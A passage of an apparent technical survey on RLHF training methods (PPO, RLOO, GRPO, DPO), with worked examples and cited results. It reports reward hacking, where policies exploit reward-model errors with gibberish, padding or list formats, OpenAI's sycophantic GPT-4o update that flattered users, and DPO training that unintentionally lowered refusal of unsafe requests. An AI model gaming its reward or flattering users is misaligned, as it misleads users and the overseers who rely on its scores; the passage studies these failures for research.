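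| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO caused most of the drop in scores on the two reading tests. On HellaSwag, SFT had already lowered the score by five points, and PPO then raised it slightly.

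The last column shows the remedy, which adds ordinary pretraining text to the objective:

J_mix = J(π) + c × average of log π(pretraining text)

At every step, the policy is also trained to predict the kind of text that GPT-3 learned from. Ouyang and colleagues weighted this objective by c = 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for each sampled answer. This restored most of the lost performance, and labellers liked the answers about as much as before. Most of the published InstructGPT results are for models trained this way. Zheng and colleagues found a similar loss on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and reduced it the same way.

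A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2.0, a hundred times its usual value, and used the original GPT-3 as the reference policy. SQuADv2 and DROP scores still did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This is probably because the penalty only measures changes in the policy's answers to the training prompts, so it does little to protect behaviour on other text directly.

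Adding pretraining text to PPO training also lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, though the paper's summary does not mention this. The 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model gave truthful and informative answers 52% of the time without pretraining text and 29% with it, compared with 19% for GPT-3. At 175 billion parameters, the figure fell from 75% to 69%. Pretraining text contains human misconceptions, so training on it may bring some of them back.

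### Treating the whole answer as one action

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argues that PPO solves problems that RLHF mostly doesn't have. PPO was designed for policies that start out random, where noisy updates can be destructive. RLHF starts from an SFT model, which already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step. The reward model also scores only complete answers, so a value model has no real reward to learn from partway through an answer.

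They tested this by changing PPO one part at a time. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0, which made the advantages depend more on the value model's predictions. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992, is much simpler. It treats the whole answer as a single action and updates the policy with

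(R(x,y) − b) ∇log π(y|x), where R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) samples k answers to the same prompt and uses the other answers' average reward as the baseline for each one:

b_i = (sum of the other k − 1 rewards) / (k − 1)

As Lambert explains, leaving out an answer's own reward makes the baseline independent of that answer, so the gradient stays correct on average.

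Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for training on mathematics, also compares answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − group average) / group standard deviation

GRPO gives this advantage to every token of the answer and keeps PPO's clipped objective. It puts the KL penalty in the loss as a separate term instead of in the reward. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

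Suppose the policy in the three-answer example writes four answers, A, B, B and C. Without the KL penalty, their advantages are as follows.

| Answer | Score | RLOO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1.33 | −1.41 | −1 |

The other three answers have an average reward of 0.67, so A's RLOO advantage is 2 − 0.67 = 1.33. With k answers, Dr. GRPO's advantages are always (k − 1)/k times RLOO's, which is three quarters in this example, so the two methods differ only in the size of the step.

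Dividing by the standard deviation makes a bigger difference. If the scores were 1.1, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9, the RLOO advantages would shrink to a tenth, but GRPO's would stay at 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. This helps when a reward model gives good and bad answers similar scores, but it hurts when the differences are only noise, because GRPO gives noise as much weight as real differences. If all four scores are equal, none of these methods learns anything from that prompt.

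RLOO and GRPO replace parts of PPO, but like PPO and unlike DPO, they sample new answers from the current policy and score them. Both train the policy to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference policy. RLOO maximises the same objective as PPO, while GRPO changes the weight of each prompt and, in its usual form, the gradient of the KL term. In the example with 7-billion-parameter networks, dropping the value model cuts memory from 252 GB to 140 GB, but developers have to generate several answers to each prompt.

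Ahmadian and colleagues compared the methods using GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the existing answers in a dataset of summaries and a dataset of dialogues.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 55.3% |
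| PPO | 67.6% | 32.0% |

The 32-point gap on dialogue is weak evidence about PPO in general. PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, so that run had probably gone wrong. The summary results are better evidence, but RLOO used more answers per prompt, and the gap between PPO and plain REINFORCE was only three points.

### When clipping still matters

Clipping becomes more important as developers reuse each batch of answers for more updates. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (CFPO) tested this with GRPO on mathematics. Training was usually stable with up to four passes over each batch, became unstable at around eight, and collapsed in most configurations at sixteen. Splitting a batch into up to eight minibatches did not cause collapse by itself, but did when combined with four passes. Ahmadian and colleagues found clipping unnecessary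 because their policy changed little between batches, so their result may not hold for runs that reuse answers heavily.

GRPO collapsed in these runs even with clipping. CFPO replaces the clipped objective with

L = ρA − |A|(ρ − 1)²/(2ε)

The second term is a penalty that grows as the ratio moves away from 1. If ε = 0.2 and a token's advantage is 0.45, the objective rises from 0.45 at a ratio of 1 to 0.495 at 1.2, then falls to 0.484 at 1.3. Clipping would give no gradient at 1.3, but CFPO's gradient pushes the ratio back towards 1.2.

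On mathematics, CFPO learned more slowly than GRPO but stayed stable at eight passes. At sixteen passes, two of the three model sizes trained with CFPO broke down. The two methods reached similar accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark, but GRPO did better on easier word problems with two of the three sizes.

CFPO also did better than clipping in RLHF on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that used RLOO's advantages. With clipping, the model's average on six general benchmarks fell 12% below the SFT model's, compared with 4% with CFPO. Its score for following precise instructions fell from 59.6 to 47.0 with clipping and to 55.6 with CFPO. The clipped version also wrote longer answers as its reward rose. Some of CFPO's benefit may come from taking smaller steps, since the comparison used the default settings without tuning the clipped version to do the same.

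### When a value model is worth its cost

Larger batches reduce the noise in the gradient, but not the bias from a value model's errors. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, used this to predict when PPO should beat GRPO. They approximate how closely an update points in the ideal direction by

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the number of answers in the batch, ν measures the noise, and c is the best agreement possible with unlimited answers. A value of 1 means that the directions match exactly.

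Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 answers, PPO's agreement is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.30. The two are equal at 1,500 answers, and at 10,000 GRPO's agreement is 0.95 and PPO's is 0.80. These numbers are illustrative, but more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, showed a broadly similar pattern.

Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. PPO generally did better than GRPO with small batches. With 256 answers per batch, GRPO matched the version of PPO that relied least on its value model, and with 1,024 it overtook the version that relied most on it. On long command-line tasks of up to 64 turns, GRPO caught up only at 2,048 answers per batch, the largest size tested. A value model was therefore most useful when computation was limited or the task was long. Once GRPO caught up, it needed less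 computation for the same result.

These findings do not transfer directly to classic RLHF. The rewards came from automatic checks instead of a reward model, and the value models received information that the policy did not, such as a reference solution to the problem. InstructGPT's value model did not receive this kind of information, so it may have been less useful at the same batch size. The command-line results also come from a single training run per setting.

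The quality of the value model matters too. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) found that value models often learn which answers are better but not how the value changes within an answer. This weakens one of the main arguments for having a value model, that it can identify the tokens responsible for a good or bad result.

Developers can check for a poor value model during training by measuring its explained variance, as *EVPO* (2026) does. This is 1 minus the ratio of the variance of the prediction errors to the variance of the rewards. If the rewards have a variance of 1 and the errors 0.7, the explained variance is 0.3, and the value model removes some of the noise. If the errors have a variance of 1.2, the explained variance is −0.2, and a constant baseline would do better. In EVPO's experiments, the sign of the explained variance reliably predicted whether the value model helped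 or hurt.

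## What happens when the policy exploits the reward model's errors

PPO makes high-scoring answers more probable, whether they score highly because people would like them or because the reward model overrates them. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from SFT models, and its errors may be larger on the different answers the policy produces as PPO changes it. If training goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while the answers get worse in people's judgement. This is over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking.

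### How one wrong score takes over

Suppose the reward model in the three-answer example scores A and B correctly, at 2 and 1, but gives the wrong answer C a score of 5 instead of 0. At β = 1, the formula for the best policy multiplies the reference probabilities by e², e and e⁵. The products are 1.48, 1.36 and 44.52, so an algorithm that solved the stated problem perfectly would produce a policy that gives C about 94% of the time. Compared with the reference policy, this policy raises the average learned score from 2.4 to 4.79 but lowers the average true score from 0.9 to 0.09.

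Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) show in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that, in general, an error in an answer's score multiplies that answer's weight in the best policy by e^(error/β). For C, the factor is 148 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.5. The weight therefore grows exponentially with the error and with 1/β. They conclude that the damage does too, but the damage is limited because the true score can only fall so far. In the example, the loss in true score compared with training on correct scores is 0.77 at β = 2, 1.28 at β = 1 and 1.71 at β = 0.5.

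In this example, the true score falls from the start because the reward model's error is on a common answer, C. In real runs the true score usually rises first, which can happen when the error is on a rarer answer. Suppose the reward model now scores C correctly but gives a score of 5 to a fourth answer, D, which is gibberish with a true score of 0. The reference policy gives D 0.1% of the time and C 29.9% of the time.

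| Policy | Probability of D | Learned score | True score | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Best at β = 2 | 0.7% | 1.17 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| Best at β = 1 | 4.5% | 1.54 | 1.31 | 0.35 |
| Best at β = 0.5 | 60% | 3.67 | 0.69 | 3.74 |
| Best at β = 0.25 | 99.9% | 5.00 | 0.00 | 6.89 |

At first the policy gains more from preferring A to C than it loses from the occasional D. Later D replaces everything else. Very few preference pairs would have contained D, so a test of the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs would probably have missed the error.

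### Measuring the rise and fall

Collecting human judgements at every stage of many training runs would cost too much, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model in place of people. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with it and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs. Finally, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model and checked the results with the gold model.

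The team compared PPO with best-of-n selection, where the reward model picks one of n answers. They measured the distance from the initial policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n the divergence has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. With a and b as fitted coefficients, the gold score followed these curves:

- Best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)
- PPO: gold score = d(a − b log d)

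The first term is the gain and the second is the damage from over-optimisation. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, or about 150 answers per prompt, and returns to zero at d = 4. The PPO curve bends down more slowly because log d grows more slowly than d. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The PPO curve is less reliable near its start, where the formula has an infinite slope.

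Larger reward models did better. Under PPO, the coefficient a was about the same at every size, while b shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, so the gold score peaked higher and at a greater divergence. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many different pairs improved the results, but making four passes over the same pairs did not. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the smaller one and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

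PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two methods have optimised. The two methods looked much more alike when their results were plotted against the learned score, and PPO reached the higher peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the true score mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The random error that Gao and colleagues consider first would make the true score rise less than the learned score, but would not make it fall. Suppose quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, because error accounts for half of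 its lead.

Gao and colleagues' experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth, but the gold model also makes mistakes. In one of their examples, the prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100, the reward model picked a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the correct answer. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the gap between the gold labels and what people want.

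### Two runs that collapsed

Huang and colleagues unintentionally produced over-optimisation in the two 1-billion-parameter runs whose KL divergence reached about 50 and 85. GPT-3.5, acting as the judge, preferred the summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, even though the full training objective had gone up and so the training curves looked successful. The policy had begun to run its words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia".

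The reward model was weak from the start. On the same pairs of summaries, the 1-billion-parameter reward models agreed with GPT-3.5 only about 40% of the time, less often than chance, compared with 73% for the 2.8-billion-parameter models and 77% for the largest. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding on reward model size. Even the smallest model, however, had predicted human choices better than chance.

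### Longer answers

Gibberish is easy to spot, but most exploits in practice overuse features that people like in moderation. Length is the best-documented example. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports that its reward model gave clearly higher scores to longer answers in a sample of 4,000 from an SFT model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) trained policies with a reward that measured only length, and this reproduced most of RLHF's improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

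That result is as much a problem for the evaluations as for the reward models, because if an answer can win by being longer, the judges must share some of the reward model's bias towards length. RLHF can teach more than length, though, since Huang and colleagues' PPO summaries also beat SFT summaries of similar length.

How the policy exploits the reward model depends on what the reward measures. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used PPO on three tasks. With a reward for summary quality, summaries became twice as long and copied longer passages from the source. With a reward for factual consistency, they became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that makes few claims is rarely wrong. With a reward for helpfulness, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists,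 so labellers' preferences don't explain the change. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies.

Some developers try to remove the bias from the reward model. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains a small extra model to estimate how much of a score comes from length, without assuming the relation is linear. The method improved results with best-of-n and DPO. PPO would be a harder test, because during training the policy can learn to exploit whatever errors remain.

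### Agreement with the user

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, three days after completing its release. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's explanation.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User ratings can favour agreeable answers, which probably increased the sycophancy. The company calls this an early assessment and says other changes, including those to memory, may have contributed.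 It doesn't name the learning algorithm, so the case is evidence about reward signals and not about PPO in particular.

OpenAI's sycophantic update is also not a clear case of reward model error, because the ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked at the time. But they were a poor measure of what was good for those users, a gap that Gao and colleagues' gold model could not capture. Tests before release missed the problem for a similar reason. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and released the update.

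### A stronger KL penalty, or stopping early

The KL penalty is the standard defence, and in the example with D, a β of 1 works well. But the penalty applies equally whether an answer has become more common because it is better or because it exploits an error.

Gao and colleagues ran most of their PPO experiments without a penalty, then tested several strengths. At a given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without it. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would, though they warn that this result may depend heavily on the other settings. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested the penalty alone, using a single reward model trained with a quarter of the labels wrong. They needed β = 0.2 to prevent over-optimisation, and the final policy was clearly worse than it could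 have been.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Advantage Sign Robustness*, trained policies with Dr. GRPO, a relative of PPO that has no value model, and used a stronger model as the gold standard. As the policy moved away from the SFT model, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current answers fell towards 50%. Near that level, its scores contained almost no information about which answers were better, but the policy was still trained on them.

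Developers could avoid this stage by stopping training early if they knew when to stop. They can't rely on the learned score, which keeps rising, and no single divergence marks the point where over-optimisation begins. In Ono and colleagues' summarisation experiment, the gold score peaked at a divergence of about 100, whereas Huang and colleagues' summarisation runs had already collapsed at 50 and 85. Developers therefore need people, or a model that played no part in training, to judge the policy's answers regularly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* suggests that the policy's internal activations could also serve as a warning sign, because they looked markedly different on over-optimised answers than on normal ones.

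### Several reward models instead of one

Separately trained reward models may make different mistakes. Suppose three of them score the wrong answer C at 5, 0.5 and 0. Averaging the scores gives 1.83, which is still far too high, while taking the lowest gives 0, which is correct. A third option is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average, so disagreement lowers the reward. With a multiplier of 0.5, C would score −0.69.

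Coste and colleagues tested these options with five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Under PPO, taking the lowest score and penalising variance each reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward model had needed) to either method prevented over-optimisation with no notable loss of quality.

If all three models score C at 5, however, the average and the minimum are both 5 and the variance is zero. Eisenstein and colleagues found this problem with real human preference data. Every member of their ensembles rewarded the same longer summaries and list-style answers, so the ensemble did too. Ensembles helped more when their members came from separate pretraining runs. In best-of-n selection on summaries, the largest such ensemble beat the SFT model 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble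 with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. That is a modest gain for five pretraining runs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved that averaging more reward models removes their independent errors and leaves their shared ones.

Ono and colleagues' comparison is less favourable to ensembles. Their ensemble used the variance penalty and had three smaller reward models, to keep the total size similar. Their method, SignCert-PO, uses one reward model and calculates how much its final layer would have to change to flip the sign of an answer's advantage. Answers whose advantage would flip easily get less weight, or a negative weight. The table shows how often each policy beat the reference answers, according to the gold model.

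| Training | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr. GRPO, one reward model | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble of three | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

On general instructions, ordinary training left both policies worse than the SFT models they started from. The ensemble made up most or all of that decline, but it did worse than a single reward model on summaries. The small size of its members can't fully explain this, because larger ones did not help the Pythia policy either. SignCert-PO did well in most settings, although another method reached 78.3% on summaries with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. SignCert-PO still needed the KL penalty, and its gold score also collapsed with β = 0.001.

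The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that developers must both limit the policy's drift and change the reward, because weaker optimisation does not repair a bad reward and even a better reward fails if optimisation is strong enough. The experiments with small KL penalties support this.

### Retraining on fresh answers

The most direct remedy is to collect comparisons of the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model on them. If the policy has started to produce D, labellers will see D and reject it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this with PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled answers to 1,000 instructions per round.

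After one round, the gold score fell below zero once the divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergences, however the team combined the data. Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, perhaps partly because the pooled set was four times as large by the end. Averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one, at least with the smallest reward models.

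Restarting each round of PPO from the SFT model was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover once they had over-optimised, partly because their answers had become too uniform for further training to change much. Restarting discards the earlier policy's progress, but the improved reward model still reflects the labellers' feedback.

The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. Gao and colleagues had used their PPO curve to predict diminishing returns. Splitting the same total distance d into k rounds should add b × d × log k to the gold score, so the second round adds 0.69 b d and the fourth only 0.29 b d. The results match this prediction only loosely, because the formula assumes that each round continues from the last, while Wolf and colleagues did better by restarting. The gold model also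 supplied labels for free, whereas human labellers must compare new responses in every round, and any errors they share will persist through all the rounds.

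## How DPO trains on preference pairs, and how it fails

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. It uses the policy's own probabilities instead of a reward model's scores, but those probabilities also have errors.

### From the exact solution to a loss

For a given reward, the best policy under the KL-penalised objective is π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues used this formula in reverse, to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best one. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives

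r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, in which the two β log Z(x) terms cancel:

r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log [π*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

In the three-answer example at β = 1, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. The logarithms of their ratios to the reference probabilities are 0.86, −0.14 and −1.14. The true scores are 2, 1 and 0, so each logarithm is below the true score by the same amount, log Z = 1.14, and the gaps between answers match the gaps between their true scores.

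The last step puts the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π*, and asks for the probabilities that best explain the labellers' choices. The loss for one pair is

L_DPO = −log σ(β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)])

This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by the implicit reward, r̂(x,y) = β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Rafailov and colleagues proved, under mild assumptions, that this substitution loses no generality. For any set of scores, some policy has implicit rewards with the same gaps between responses to the same prompt, and that policy is also the best one for those scores.

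### What one pair does to the policy

The gradient of the loss is

∇L_DPO = −β σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) × [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

A training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other. The factor σ(r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w)) weights each pair, as in the reward model's gradient, so a pair that the policy already ranks correctly by a wide margin has almost no effect. Without this weight, every pair would count equally however wide its margin became, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate.

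Suppose the first pair is "A over B" and β is 1. The policy starts as a copy of the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero, the weight is 0.5 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If the policy has a separate logit for each answer, a step with a learning rate of 0.4 raises A's logit by 0.2 and lowers B's by 0.2. A's probability rises from 0.20 to 0.26 and B's falls from 0.50 to 0.43. The probability of C, a wrong answer, also rises, from 0.30 to 0.31, although no labeller compared it with anything. The gap in implicit reward between A and B is now 0.4, so the weight of the next "A over B" pair falls to 0.40.

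With many labels, opposing votes balance as they do for a reward model. If labellers choose A over B 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when the implicit rewards differ by 1, as the true scores do. A smaller β means the probabilities must change much more to reach that gap. At β = 0.1, the odds of the model producing A rather than B must rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

### What training needs

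The whole training loop is short.

```
start the policy from the reference policy

for each batch of preference pairs (x, y_w, y_l):
    u_w  ← log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)
    u_l  ← log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)
    loss ← average of −log σ(β × (u_w − u_l))
    step the policy to reduce the loss
```

DPO uses two models and a fixed dataset, and it generates no text during training. With 7-billion-parameter networks, the two models take 126 GB of memory, half of PPO's total. Because the answers never change, developers can compute the reference log-probabilities once, store them and unload the reference policy.

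Ideally, the answers in the dataset come from the reference policy. When they come from other models, as in most public datasets, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference policy to imitate the preferred answers, which reduces the mismatch between that policy and the models that produced the answers.

### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The gradient pushes the preferred answer's probability up, but in practice that probability often falls during training. Huang and colleagues saw the implicit rewards of both the preferred and the rejected summaries generally decline. This can happen because the loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards. All the trained policies in the next table have a gap of exactly 1 between A and B at β = 1, so they have the same loss on comparisons of A and B.

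| Policy | A | B | C | Average true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Best policy, π* | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 1.38 |
| Trained on A and B, separate logits | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Trained on A and B, shared features | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 0.22 |

When each answer has its own logit, training on A over B always makes A more probable. Real networks share parameters between answers, so the same training can make A less probable, as the last row shows. In that example, each answer has two fixed features, (2, 1) for A, (2, 2) for B and (−1, −1) for C. An answer's logit is h₁ times its first feature plus h₂ times its second, and training can change only h₁ and h₂. Starting values of h₁ = −0.75 and h₂ = 0.92 give the usual reference probabilities.

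A and B have the same first feature, so changing h₁ doesn't affect the gap between their logits. The only way to raise A's logit relative to B's is to lower h₂. Lowering h₂ by 1 reduces A's logit by 1 and B's by 2, and raises C's by 1. The gap reaches its target, but A's probability falls from 20% to 8%, while the probability of C, the wrong answer, rises to 85%.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and produced it in real models with a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. Each answer was one token. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01. This displacement was catastrophic because the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to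 prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because most of the probability went to other spellings of "yes".

Their explanation works like the two-feature example. A language model represents each token as a vector, and words with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" removes much of what they share, which is the negative meaning, and the remaining direction may favour "Yes". For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts how badly a pair will cause displacement:

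CHES = h_w · h_l − h_w · h_w

The vectors h_w and h_l are the sums of the network's internal representations over the tokens of the preferred and the rejected answer. The dot means multiplying two vectors component by component and adding the results. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. In the two-feature example, the corresponding calculation is 6 − 5 = 1, and the positive result means A's logit falls.

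To test the score, the team trained three models on subsets of 512 pairs from two public datasets. The log-probability of the preferred answers fell more in subsets with higher scores, and rose in the lowest-scoring subsets. A simpler measure of similarity, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict the fall.

### A refusal experiment

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to each request, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, with refusals counted as better. Both models already refused most requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. In those cases, a reward model chose the better answer.

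DPO training on these pairs made the models refuse less often, the opposite of its intended effect. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The training data contained no reward for helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result. Much of the probability lost from the preferred refusals had shifted to answers that complied.

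Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer, also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates by less. So two nearly identical answers make a poor preference pair for DPO, even when the label is correct.

### Is a falling probability always a problem?

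Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues argue in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that some decline in the likelihood of preferred answers is expected. If developers first train the reference policy to imitate the preferred answers, those answers resemble samples from the reference policy. The average of log(π/π_ref) over such samples is −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever π differs from π_ref. In the three-answer example, even the best policy at β = 1 has an average of −0.24 on answers drawn from the reference policy. In the paper's experiments, win rates first rose as the preferred answers became less likely, and fell only later.

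This argument is compatible with the refusal experiment. A developer can learn little from a fall in probability without knowing which answers gained it. In open-ended writing, the lost probability may well go to another good answer. *Unintentional Unalignment* itself suggests that displacement is often benign in general instruction following, where DPO works well. In mathematics, however, few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier findings that DPO tends to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning, and connects them with displacement.

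Displacement may have causes other than similar pairs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one training step on a single pair made the preferred answer more likely, as intended, and suggests that displacement can arise when updates for different pairs affect one another. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a "squeezing effect", in which pushing down an already unlikely answer moves probability to whatever the model finds most likely. Suppose a model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and training pushes down the last. The logits of the other two rise in proportion to their probabilities, so a step of size 1 changes the probabilities to about 96%, 4% and 0.2%. The second token loses more than half its probability although training did not push it down directly, and a preferred answer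 that uses that token becomes less likely too.

Adding an SFT term to the DPO loss can stabilise the implicit reward of preferred answers. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), a length-normalised version of DPO with this term kept that reward between −0.072 and 0.052, while the implicit reward of rejected answers fell to −14.2. The model still lost ability on tasks outside the training data.

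### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO can over-optimise even though it does not search for answers that a reward model overrates. A DPO policy's probability for any answer equals π_ref(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)/β), where r̂ is the implicit reward. If the implicit reward for an answer is too high, the policy already gives that answer too much probability.

In the same 2024 paper, Rafailov and colleagues tested for over-optimisation in summarisation. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β, using DPO and two variants of its loss. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved further from the reference policy, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most runs of the largest model performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest model started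 to over-optimise almost immediately.

The results also fitted the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for PPO. But a simple quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about equally well, so the match is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than it may seem.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the dataset covering only a tiny part of all possible answers. Many policies therefore reach the same minimum loss, and some of them put most of their probability on answers that no labeller compared. When the researchers trained a small network on a single pair in an artificial task, DPO and both variants moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair, and both sequences in the pair became less likely.

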